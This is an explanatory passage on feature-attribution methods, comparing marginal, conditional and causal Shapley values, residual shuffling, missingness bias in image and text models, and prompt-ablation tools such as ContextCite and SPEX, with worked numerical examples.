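Suppose income and debt have a correlation of 0.8 on the normal scale, so the predicted income is 0.8 times the debt. One applicant has a debt of 2 and an income of 1.3, and another has a debt of −1 and an income of 0.1. If ordinary shuffling swaps their incomes, the second applicant has an income of 1.3, which is 3.5 residual standard deviations above the −0.8 predicted from their debt. Swapping the residuals, −0.3 and 0.9, instead gives incomes of 2.5 and −1.1, both within 1.5 residual standard deviations of the predictions.

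The conversion in step 1 matters because residuals can be swapped between cases only if they have the same distribution in every case. On the original scale, the distribution often varies. For example, when two strongly correlated features ranged from 0 to 1, shuffling their raw residuals pushed some values outside that range. When features are jointly normal, each residual is independent of the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues use this to prove that the altered cases have the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the features.

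They tested the method on Hooker and Mentch's ten features, but with a different right answer. They took the importance that each feature would have if the model were the true rule and the feature came from its conditional distribution:

| Features | Coefficient | Correct importance, correlation 0 | Correct importance, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
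| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

The exact values for x₃ to x₁₀ don't depend on the correlation, so their rise of about 5 per cent must be numerical error. The fall for x₁ and x₂ is real, so they now belong below x₇, whose coefficient is half as large as theirs. Ranking by coefficient would put them level with x₃. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that marginal and conditional importance measures often differ drastically when features are highly correlated, and here the two studies differ even on which ranking is correct.

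At a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling gave x₁ and x₂ about the same importance as without correlation for linear models and neural networks, but higher importance for random forests. Shuffling the residuals gave nearly correct values for linear models and neural networks. The values for random forests varied more, and the forests also predicted less accurately. Replacing a feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that keeps the feature's correlations with other features, gave similar results.

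Borgonovo and colleagues also built two importance measures from ALE's small steps. One was far from the correct values, and the other gave x₁ and x₂ as much importance as x₃, as if all features were independent. The second result matches the coefficients, so it is wrong only by the conditional standard.

The simulated test was easy for the new method because the features come from a Gaussian copula, exactly as the method assumes. A harder test used data on 506 districts around Boston, with a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of features and predicted house values in thousands of dollars. Ordinary shuffling of one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the average squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. Shuffling the residuals instead raised the error by only 0.72, while using knockoffs raised it by 54. In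 theory the two methods agree when a Gaussian copula describes the features and the model predicts perfectly, so this large gap suggests that the Gaussian copula assumption fails here.

SHAP can query the same regression on inputs far from the data. For an entry with a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, SHAP credited the property tax rate with 448, and one of the model outputs behind that credit was about −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected by shuffling. Its outputs are averages of house values in the training data, so it can't predict a negative price for any input.

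## How are parts of an image, a text or a time series removed?

In a table, an explanation method can replace an applicant's income with somebody else's, because the income column means the same thing for everyone. A pixel's position in a photograph has no such fixed meaning. The pixel in row 80 and column 120 may show a dog's ear in one picture and sky in the next, so copying the sky pixel into the first picture puts a blue speck on the dog. No pixel value means "unknown" either, since black and grey are colours that a photograph can contain. Deleting a word changes a text and can reverse its meaning. The film review "Her acting never fails to impress" becomes a complaint without "never". In a hospital record, a heart rate of zero means that the heart has stopped, so zero can't stand for a missing measurement.

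Methods for images, text and time series usually treat a patch of pixels, a word, a sentence or a measurement at one time as a feature, and to remove it they must replace it with something.

### Painting over part of an image

The simplest options are to paint the missing region black or grey, cover it with random noise, or blur it. All assume that the classifier will treat the altered region as uninformative. Blurring leaves large objects visible.

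Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from the input of two classifiers. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because it slides small filters across the picture and can't process a picture with holes. The other classifier, ViT-S, is a vision transformer that cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a set, so they could leave patches out.

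As more patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 increasingly classified photographs as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", regardless of what they showed. A grid of black squares resembles a crossword. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for changes in output caused by the placeholder rather than the missing information. ResNet-50's prediction often changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions bore little relation to the original ones. The transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class.

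The bias carries over to explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours for the missing regions and compared the highest-credited patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but that proves little, because no colour reached the model. In a second test, they removed the highest-credited patches and recorded how soon the prediction changed. ResNet-50's prediction changed no sooner when its own explanation chose the patches than when they were chosen at random. The transformer's prediction changed clearly sooner with its own explanation than with random patches or explanations borrowed from other models.

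An auditor who can only send pictures to a transformer can't leave patches out, because that requires control over how the transformer runs. An owner can also retrain the network on pictures with half the patches missing. Retraining made ResNet-50 much more stable, but the explanation then describes the retrained network.

### Filling the gap with a generative model

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) instead fills the removed region using a neural network that generates plausible content from the visible part, which makes this the conditional approach for images. The method then searches for a small region that keeps the classifier's confidence high when the network fills in everything else. Although this search needs the classifier's gradients, a method that only queries the classifier can use the same filling step.

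One study compared six ways of filling in the removed part of an image, using 50,000 ImageNet pictures and two scores for which lower is better. The localisation error is the share of pictures in which a box around the credited region does not match a box that a person drew around the object. The saliency metric is lower when the credited region is small and the classifier still recognises the object from that region alone.

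| Filling | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest generator, the adversarial network, came first on one score and last on the other. A centred box covering half of every picture would have had a localisation error of only 46.9 per cent. Chang and colleagues reply that a few telling pixels are often enough for the classifier, so a good explanation needn't cover the whole object. This is plausible, but the case for generative filling then rests largely on a score that favours small regions. Better support comes from a more direct test, in which they hid random parts of 1,000 pictures. The classifier gave the target class a higher probability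 when either generative model filled the hidden parts than when they were filled with average colour, blur or noise.

Even a perfect generator behaves like the conditional approach. If a method hides a goose's head, the generator uses the visible body to fill in another goose's head. The classifier's confidence stays high, so the method gives the head no credit at that step, even if the classifier relies on heads.

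Newer work uses better generators. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, build generative filling into LIME, because simpler fillings leave visible artefacts that can mislead the classifier. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to repaint the parts given the most credit to show the classifier's second-choice class. It repaints at most half of the picture, because beyond that the generator often adds another object of the second class, and so introduces evidence as well as removing it. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) objects that generative filling adds a second black box to the explanation. If a strange patch gets high credit, the user can't easily tell whether the classifier or the generator is responsible.

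### Removing words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A method can delete a token, set its internal representation to zero, or replace it with a special token that stands for padding, an unknown word or a masked one. Even a replacement that seems harmless can have a large effect. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered that to 0.890. On the paper's scale, the base-2 logarithm of the odds, the comma would get a credit of about 2.5.

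They propose the conditional approach instead, averaging the classifier's output over the words that could have stood in place of the removed one, weighted by how probable each is given the rest of the text. The probabilities come from BERT, a language model trained largely to guess masked words. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so they save time by skipping candidates with a probability below 0.00001.

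Kim and colleagues tested averaging on film reviews in which people had labelled individual words as positive, negative or neutral. Across 500 explanations, neutral words got an average credit of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced the words. The ten highest-credited words included 72 per cent of the positive words in a review, against 64 per cent with zeros. They also measured how quickly the prediction fell when they replaced the highest-credited words. Averaging scored 0.497, against 0.528 for zeros and 0.517 for the unknown-word token, where lower is better. The replacements in this last test also came from BERT, which favours the method.

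Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reached a less favourable result. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews and on judging how two sentences relate. Then they removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random in five ways and measured accuracy. They reasoned that the same information was missing each time, so any difference in accuracy must come from the placeholder. The mask token and a setting that makes the model ignore a position did best. Accuracy with zeros was up to 10.45 points lower than with the mask token, and averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

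The two studies use BERT differently. Kim and colleagues usually remove one word, so BERT can use the rest of the sentence to guess it. With 80 per cent of the words gone, BERT has little context, which is why Kim and colleagues stopped their replacement test at 20 per cent. If the conditional probabilities were exact and the classifier were perfect, averaging would give the most accurate predictions possible from the remaining words. The low accuracy of averaging therefore suggests that BERT's guesses are poor rather than that averaging is flawed, but a method that needs many sets of known words can't avoid those guesses.

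Hase and colleagues also explain why unfamiliar placeholders matter even when we only want to describe one trained model. If a classifier is trained on single words and we explain each word by swapping it for the mask token, every word's credit depends on the model's output for the mask token by itself. No training example determined that output. A different random seed could therefore change every credit while the model still classified all real words the same way, and few people expect an explanation to depend on the seed.

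Choosing how to remove words is harder for newer language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and states that this introduces no off-data artefacts. That claim has some basis for BERT, which saw mask tokens in its original training, but a chat model trained to predict the next word normally didn't. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts masking as valid only if the model saw masked texts in training. Deleting tokens can also cause problems. *TabSHAP* (2026) points out that removing the "5" from "Age: 50" changes the age to zero rather than hiding it, and therefore removes the whole entry.

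### Training for gaps, or correcting for them

Hase and colleagues recommend adding to the training data a copy of every text with most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between placeholders.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model. A classifier with m classes produces a list of m scores, z. Their method, MCal, replaces z with Wz + b, where W is an m × m matrix and b is a list of m numbers, so a classifier with two classes needs only six parameters. MCal fits W and b so that the corrected scores for a partly hidden input predict, as well as possible, the class that the model gave the complete input. The fitting problem is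 convex, so any local optimum is the best one overall.

MCal was tested on eight medical datasets of scans, exam questions and tables, using a vision transformer, the language model Llama 3.1 8B and boosted trees. The correction reduced the bias, often by more than retraining did. Fitting a separate correction for each share of hidden features worked better than using the same correction for every share. On two of the three tables, the trees' built-in handling of missing values led to more bias than filling in the mean did.

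MCal learns to predict the full output from an incomplete input, so it is in effect a very small surrogate model and moves the outputs towards the conditional approach. Its measure of bias compares how often the model predicts each class before and after features are hidden, but this measure needn't be zero for an ideal method. If 60 per cent of scans show a tumour and everything is hidden, the best guess is always "tumour", so the share of tumour predictions should rise from 60 to 100 per cent.

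### Dropping parts of a prompt

Someone who can reach a large language model only through a company's interface can't retrain it or change how it processes a prompt, but can remove text from the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find which sentences of a supplied text led to a statement in the answer.

1. It splits the text into sentences and makes, say, 32 shortened versions, each keeping a random half of the sentences on average.
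2. For each version, it asks how probable the original statement would be. It doesn't generate a new answer.
3. It fits a linear model to these probabilities and uses the weights as credits.

The linear model predicts the log-odds of the statement, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1:

$$\log\frac{p_S}{1-p_S} \approx b + \sum_{j\in S} w_j$$

S is the set of sentences that remain, and p_S is the probability of the statement given those sentences. The fit uses LASSO, a regression that sets most weights to zero, so 32 shortened versions can be enough for a text of 98 sentences if only a few sentences matter. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 shortened versions, and notes that the data alone can't determine that many weights. In that case, the regression returns a few sentences even when many matter.

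Adding up weights also assumes that sentences don't interact. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the model gives the statement a probability of 0.9 if it sees at least one of them and 0.1 if it sees neither. An ordinary linear fit to the four possible versions gives each sentence a weight of 2.2 and predicts the following.

| Sentences kept | Actual probability | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
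| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Either one | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The fit predicts a clear drop when one sentence goes, but there is none.

SPEX, by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, adds terms for combinations:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

T ranges over sets of prompt parts. The formula adds F(T) if S contains an even number of the parts in T and subtracts it if the number is odd. It reproduces the two-sentence example exactly when it includes a term for the pair. It can also represent "never fails" as a unit, whereas methods that credit single words count "never" and "fails" as two separate signs of praise.

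With 100 parts there are about 75 million possible combinations of five, so SPEX assumes that nearly all the F(T) are close to zero. It chooses which parts to mask using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy channel, and decodes the few large terms from the outputs. This still takes about 20,000 queries for 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that when a large combination matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so *ProxySPEX* fits them to the outputs and reads the important combinations from the trees. This cuts the number of queries roughly tenfold.

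### How well do the fitted models predict new removals?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They compared the order of probabilities that ContextCite predicted for new random removals with the actual order. With only 32 shortened versions, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the text as the most influential sentence in more than 95 per cent of cases.

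Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 new random removals per example, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. For long inputs, SPEX was up to 20 per cent better than methods without interactions. Butler and colleagues found that their version beat the sparse linear model by 15 to 25 per cent on average, and that the linear model stopped improving with more queries. In such tests, SHAP's credits had an R² below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. This is partly because KernelSHAP's weights emphasise prompts with almost everything or almost nothing removed, while the test removes about half.

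The good scores are limited evidence because the new removals used for testing come from the same random procedure as those used for fitting. High accuracy on prompts with half the words masked doesn't guarantee accuracy on a prompt with one sentence cut, which is the case most users have in mind. It also doesn't show that a half-masked prompt is a fair substitute for missing information.

In one question with 128 sentences of background, SPEX picked out exactly the three that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the human labels are a flat list, so they can't confirm that the model combined the sentences in the way SPEX reports. A case study gave GPT-4o mini a reversed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley was heading away from the people and there was no reason to pull the lever. The model got it wrong 92.1 per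 cent of the time. SPEX found a combination of "trolley" (twice), "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle, which fits the result but needs a separate test.

### Memory, refusals and missing probabilities

A shortened prompt may also leave the answer unchanged because the model learned it in training. For example, deleting a sentence that says Paris is the capital of France will hardly affect the answer to a question about the capital. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers removal tests unsuitable for large language models for this reason, and because unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer. The first objection seems too strong, because a credit of zero is correct if the model didn't need the sentence, although it doesn't show that the model didn't use it.

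Removing one sentence at a time is a riskier way to detect stored knowledge. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that attributes an answer to the model's memory if no single removal lowers the answer's probability. In the example with two sentences that state the same fact, the rule would attribute the answer to memory because neither removal has any effect, even though deleting both sentences cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few queries are enough to approximate the effects of all single removals at once, but a better approximation can't fix this problem.

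ContextCite also needs the probability of a given statement, which Sridhar and colleagues note that interfaces often don't return. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) evaluates explanations without these probabilities. Its evaluation generates a new answer from the shortened prompt, and a second language model judges whether that answer still implies the original sentence. This works with any interface, but the result also depends on the judge.

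### Time series

Patient records pose the same problem as tables, and each value also depends on earlier ones. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains models that predict a patient's chance of survival from repeated visits. It divides time into intervals and treats each measurement in each interval, such as albumin in year two, as a separate player in the Shapley calculation.

The marginal version fills a patient's missing entries with another patient's values from the same times, so the patient's albumin may jump between two people's levels from one visit to the next. The conditional version predicts each missing value from the previous interval with a linear formula and adds normally distributed noise. It is only partly conditional because it ignores later values, so a known value in year three does not affect how the method fills in year two.

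They compared both versions with known correct credits for two neural networks, using artificial data with strong dependence over time. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error.

| Filling | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random credits, for comparison | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

Conditional filling halved the error for one network but doubled it for the other, where it did no better than random credits. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear dependence in the data.

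On records of 312 patients with a liver disease, the marginal version gave the last visit almost all the credit for Dynamic-DeepHit's predictions, while the conditional version gave earlier visits a larger share. Anokhina and colleagues think marginal filling may be biased towards the last visit. But its result could equally be accurate if the network makes little use of earlier visits, since conditional filling would still credit those visits for helping to predict later ones. Anokhina and colleagues' test on real data can't settle this, because it replaces the highest-credited entries with values from other patients, which they acknowledge favours the marginal version.

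## Which assumption fits which purpose?

Several of the comparisons so far used a benchmark that favored one approach from the start. Janzing and colleagues scored credits against a formula that is itself the marginal answer, while the retrained forests in the drug survey measured the same thing as conditional credits. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither approach is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the credits should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". For example, a refused applicant wants credits that are true to the model, since they show what the bank's program did, including its mistakes. A biologist who trains a model on patients' genes wants to learn about the genes, and would accept any other model that predicts equally well. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) still repeats this view as the standard position.

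### Three studies

Chen, Janizek and colleagues support their view with three studies. The first is the health survey described earlier, in which body mass index received credit under the conditional approach even though the model didn't use it. Adding it to the explanation also made the other features look less important. The study shows how the approaches differ but not which is better, because nobody knows how much credit body mass index deserves. The amount of credit also depends on the estimator, which treated all five features as jointly normal.

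The second study used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value, changed as many as ten of them to their average values one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

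This result holds because the log odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. A feature's marginal credit is therefore its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and setting the feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that amount. No other ranking can lower the log odds faster than the ranking by marginal credit. Suppose the log odds are 3x₁ + x₂, the features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the applicant is at (1, 2). The marginal credits are 3 and 2, while the conditional credits are 1 and 4. Someone who followed the conditional ranking would reset x₂ first and lower the log odds by 2 instead of 3.

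The loan study therefore confirms that marginal credits describe the effect of editing a linear model's inputs. It provides little evidence about whether applicants could use these credits, since the features included age, which no applicant can change to the average.

For the third study, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso regression and ranked the genes by the average size of their credits. Up to each position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal ranking, and both did better than a random order.

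Lasso itself causes much of the problem. Suppose two genes have identical readings and a joint effect of 2. Lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 2 for both (2, 0) and (1, 1), so it may drop either gene. If it drops the causal one, that gene's marginal credit is zero. Elastic Net, a related regression, also penalises the sum of the coefficients' squares, which is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so it tends to keep both genes.

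When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, marginal credits recovered more causal genes and worked about as well as conditional credits had with Lasso. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. The study supports spreading credit over correlated genes, which either the model or the explanation method can do. A scientist who trains the model can switch to Elastic Net, but an auditor has to take the model as it is. Chen and colleagues leave open whether either remedy works for nonlinear models.

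### The objection that neither choice is satisfactory

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional approaches a "catch-22". The marginal approach relies on the model's outputs for inputs unlike the data. The conditional approach avoids such inputs but requires another model of how the features depend on each other, and the credit it gives each feature depends on which features the explanation includes.

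In the earlier lending example, income added 6 or 12 points and debt added 2 or 8, depending on which became known first, so their credits were 9 and 5. Now add a third column that always equals debt, and treat the example's outputs as conditional averages. Learning the copy after debt changes nothing, and the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac13\cdot 6 + \tfrac23\cdot 12 = 10, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \phi_{\text{copy}} = \tfrac13\cdot 2 + \tfrac16\cdot 8 = 2$$

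Debt and its copy together now get 4 points instead of 5, and income gains a point. If debt were a protected trait and its copy a postcode that matched it perfectly, the trait would get 5 points in one fairness audit and 2 in another.

Kumar and colleagues also object to the Shapley value itself, even when features are independent and the two approaches agree. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, all of them get equal credit, whatever their values. For f = x₁x₂x₃ and the case (10, 1, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets a third. Equal credit is reasonable for someone asking what happens when a feature becomes unknown, since losing any of the three brings the average output to zero. But it would mislead someone who wants to know which feature to change, because raising x₃ by 1 multiplies the output by 11, while raising x₁ by 1 increases it by a tenth.

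Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that having two definitions isn't a critical flaw, because each is meaningful in the right context. This answers the complaint that no single definition is correct, but it doesn't resolve the difficulties within each approach or address the multiplication example. In practice the two positions are closer than they seem, since Kumar and colleagues also conclude that explanation methods should start from specific uses.

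A later paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for features that are irrelevant to a prediction and zero for relevant ones. How damaging this is depends on what "irrelevant" means. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a guarantor or collateral, and that half of all applicants have a guarantor and half, independently, have collateral. For an applicant with only a guarantor, the missing collateral is irrelevant in the sense that the guarantor is enough for approval. Its Shapley value is still −1/8, because lacking collateral lowers the chance of approval when the guarantor is unknown. The two results are compatible, since the Shapley value measures the average effect of lacking collateral, not whether the guarantor is enough.

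### When the question is about causes in the world

An explanation can be true to the data without reflecting the causes behind it. *Shapley Explanations*, a review of these methods, gives the example of a model that predicts default from loan amount, income and savings. An applicant may ask what would happen if they stated a higher income on the form, or if they actually earned more. Suppose each extra thousand euros of income lowers the predicted risk by 0.2 percentage points, and each extra thousand of savings lowers it by 0.5. Stating 10,000 euros more then lowers the predicted risk by 2 points, while actually earning 10,000 more and saving a tenth of it lowers the predicted risk by 2.5 points.

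Heskes, Sijben and colleagues define credits for the second kind of question in *Causal Shapley Values*:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression to mean changing the model's inputs. Here it means changing the features in the world, so anything they influence changes too. The earlier *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional value function but counts only the orders in which causes become known before their effects. The rule can also be reversed to favour immediate causes. Both versions give up the symmetry axiom.

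A model of bicycle rentals with two features, season and temperature, shows how the four methods differ. Let x₁ score how summery the date is and x₂ how warm the day is. Both average zero, and given the value of either one, the expected value of the other is 0.8 times that value. The model predicts x₁ + 2x₂, in hundreds of rentals above the average. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 3. Season influences temperature, but not the reverse.

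When only season is known to be 1, the marginal approach leaves temperature at its average of 0, so the output is 1. The other approaches use the expected temperature for that season, 0.8, which gives 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. When only temperature is known to be 1, the conditional approach uses the season score expected at that temperature, about 0.8, so its output is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. The causal approach models the effect of making the day warmer. This wouldn't change the date, so the season score stays at 0 on average and the output is 2.

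| Method | Output, season known | Output, temperature known | Credit, season | Credit, temperature | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Conditional | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | None |
| Causal | 2.6 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Which features come first, and why the others depend on each other |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 2.6 | Not used | 2.6 | 0.4 | Which features come first |

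Season's causal credit of 1.8 is the sum of a direct effect of 1, through its own term in the model, and an indirect effect of 0.8, through temperature.

The causal credits would change if the same correlation had a different cause. If a hidden common cause produced it, setting either feature would not change the other, and the causal credits would equal the marginal ones. If the two features influenced each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do, the causal credits would equal the conditional ones. The data look the same in all these cases, so the user has to specify which one applies.

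Neither method needs a complete causal diagram. In the R and Python package *shapr* (2025), the user supplies a partial order and groups the features they can't order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify whether a common cause explains the dependence within each group. Both methods then require estimating the conditional distributions, which introduces errors.

Asymmetric values require less knowledge, but they don't distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence. They can also change abruptly when the user specifies an order that makes no difference to the data. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when two independent yes-or-no features differ, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of ¼. If the user declares that the first feature comes before the second, the first gets 0 and the second ½, even if the causal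 link between them has zero strength. This happens because knowing the first feature alone doesn't help predict the output, and the calculation now leaves out the order in which that feature comes last. Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that wrong causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert check that information.

Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on bicycle rental data from Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal method assigned nearly the same credits on both days, mostly to temperature. The asymmetric method gave most of the credit to season, and the causal method divided the credit between the two. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal method because people tend to compare events with what is normal, and 13 degrees is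 cool for October but mild for December. Their argument is about what people find natural, and they say user studies still have to confirm it. Someone checking the model could reasonably prefer the marginal explanation, since the model received almost the same temperature on both days.

Causal Shapley values still explain the model's prediction, not the real outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example where X influences M and M influences Y, as an exposure might cause a disease and the disease a symptom. A model predicts M as the average of X and Y. When both features are 1, Y gets a causal credit of 0.125, although changing the symptom would not change the disease. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) contrasts this with do-Shapley values, which replace the model's prediction in the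 value function with the outcome itself. Y would then get no credit. That paper's own method assigns credit to the links between features and needs a full causal diagram.

If nobody knows the diagram, *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates one from the data with a standard algorithm. This makes the method easier to apply, but Frye, Rowat and Feige note that such algorithms vary greatly in performance, and a wrong arrow in the diagram leads to incorrect credits.

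### A refused applicant

An applicant who asks why the bank's model refused them is asking about the model itself, so marginal credits fit, preferably computed against a comparison group such as accepted applicants. Conditional credits could attribute the refusal to a feature the model never used.

No kind of Shapley value reliably shows a person what to change to raise their score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score 2 − (x − 1)², where x is a standard normal feature. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets a credit of +2. Since x is above its average and its credit is positive, the person might try to raise it further. But 2 is the highest possible score, and raising x to 2 would lower the score to 1.

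It is better to query the model on the changed application. Counterfactual explanation methods do this systematically by searching for changes that would reverse the decision, and some consider only features a person can alter. If the applicant would actually earn more, rather than just report a higher income on the form, the query must also include the effects on savings and other features.

The choice can also affect how confident people feel. In a study of case reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, no version reliably made decisions more accurate. But compared with no explanation, conditional credits multiplied the odds of a reviewer reporting higher confidence by 1.58. Marginal credits multiplied them by only 1.11, a difference that could be due to chance.

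### An auditor looking for proxies

Conditional credits can help to reveal proxies for a trait, such as race, that a lender's model doesn't use. But an auditor who has data on race can calculate part of what they measure directly. When race becomes known first, its contribution is the average prediction for the applicant's racial group minus the average for everybody.

Causal order matters when some influences are acceptable. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a neural network on census data to predict high incomes, and required sex, age, race and native country to become known before features such as marital status and occupation. Sex had fairly small ordinary conditional credit but the largest asymmetric credit, because it helps to predict the later features. The asymmetric credit shows how much of the model's accuracy sex alone could provide, but not whether the routes through the later features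 are fair.

Reversing the order, so that department becomes known before gender, can test for unfair routes. In a simulated admissions process, 80 per cent of women but only 20 per cent of men applied to the more competitive department. The college admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, although gender played no part once the department was known. In a second version, referrals that were missing from the data also favoured men, and the college admitted 64 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women. With the order reversed, gender's credit was close to zero for the first college and clearly positive for the second, even though their admission rates were similar.

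The test depends on the auditor's decision that choice of department is an acceptable route. The college would still pass the test if it had steered women towards the competitive department.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that trains a second model to predict people's protected trait from the Shapley values of their features. If the second model does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently. The test can detect this even when the original model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the average outcomes are equal.

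The marginal approach has an advantage here, although proxies are usually associated with conditional credits. Suppose a model uses only income, which is unrelated to the trait, while neighbourhood depends on both income and the trait. The marginal credits vary only with income, so the second model can't use them to predict the trait. The conditional approach also gives credit to neighbourhood. That credit carries information about where a person lives, and therefore about the trait, so the test would flag a model whose predictions are unrelated to the trait.

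### A scientist

A scientist usually wants to learn about the world, but a feature can still be "important" in several senses. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease, whether it adds information to all the other biomarkers, or whether a few cheaper ones could replace it. The paper stresses that no importance score can answer more than one of these questions. For example, if one biomarker fully determines the disease and a second is a noisy copy of it, the second is informative alone but adds nothing to the first.

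Marginal replacement can give the wrong answer to even the simplest of these questions. Ewald and colleagues construct an example in which the outcome is independent of x₁, a second feature x₂ always equals x₁, and the model is x₁ − x₂. The outcome and both features have a variance of 1, and the model always outputs 0, so its average squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, which gives x₁ an importance of 2 although it has no connection with the outcome. Drawing x₁ conditionally on x₂ would leave the error at 1 and give the correct importance of zero.

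Conditional methods suit a scientist better for this reason, provided the model predicts well and the estimate of the conditional distribution is good. They still measure only association. A gene can help to predict a drug response because it causes the response or because another gene controls both, and only causal assumptions or an experiment can distinguish the two.

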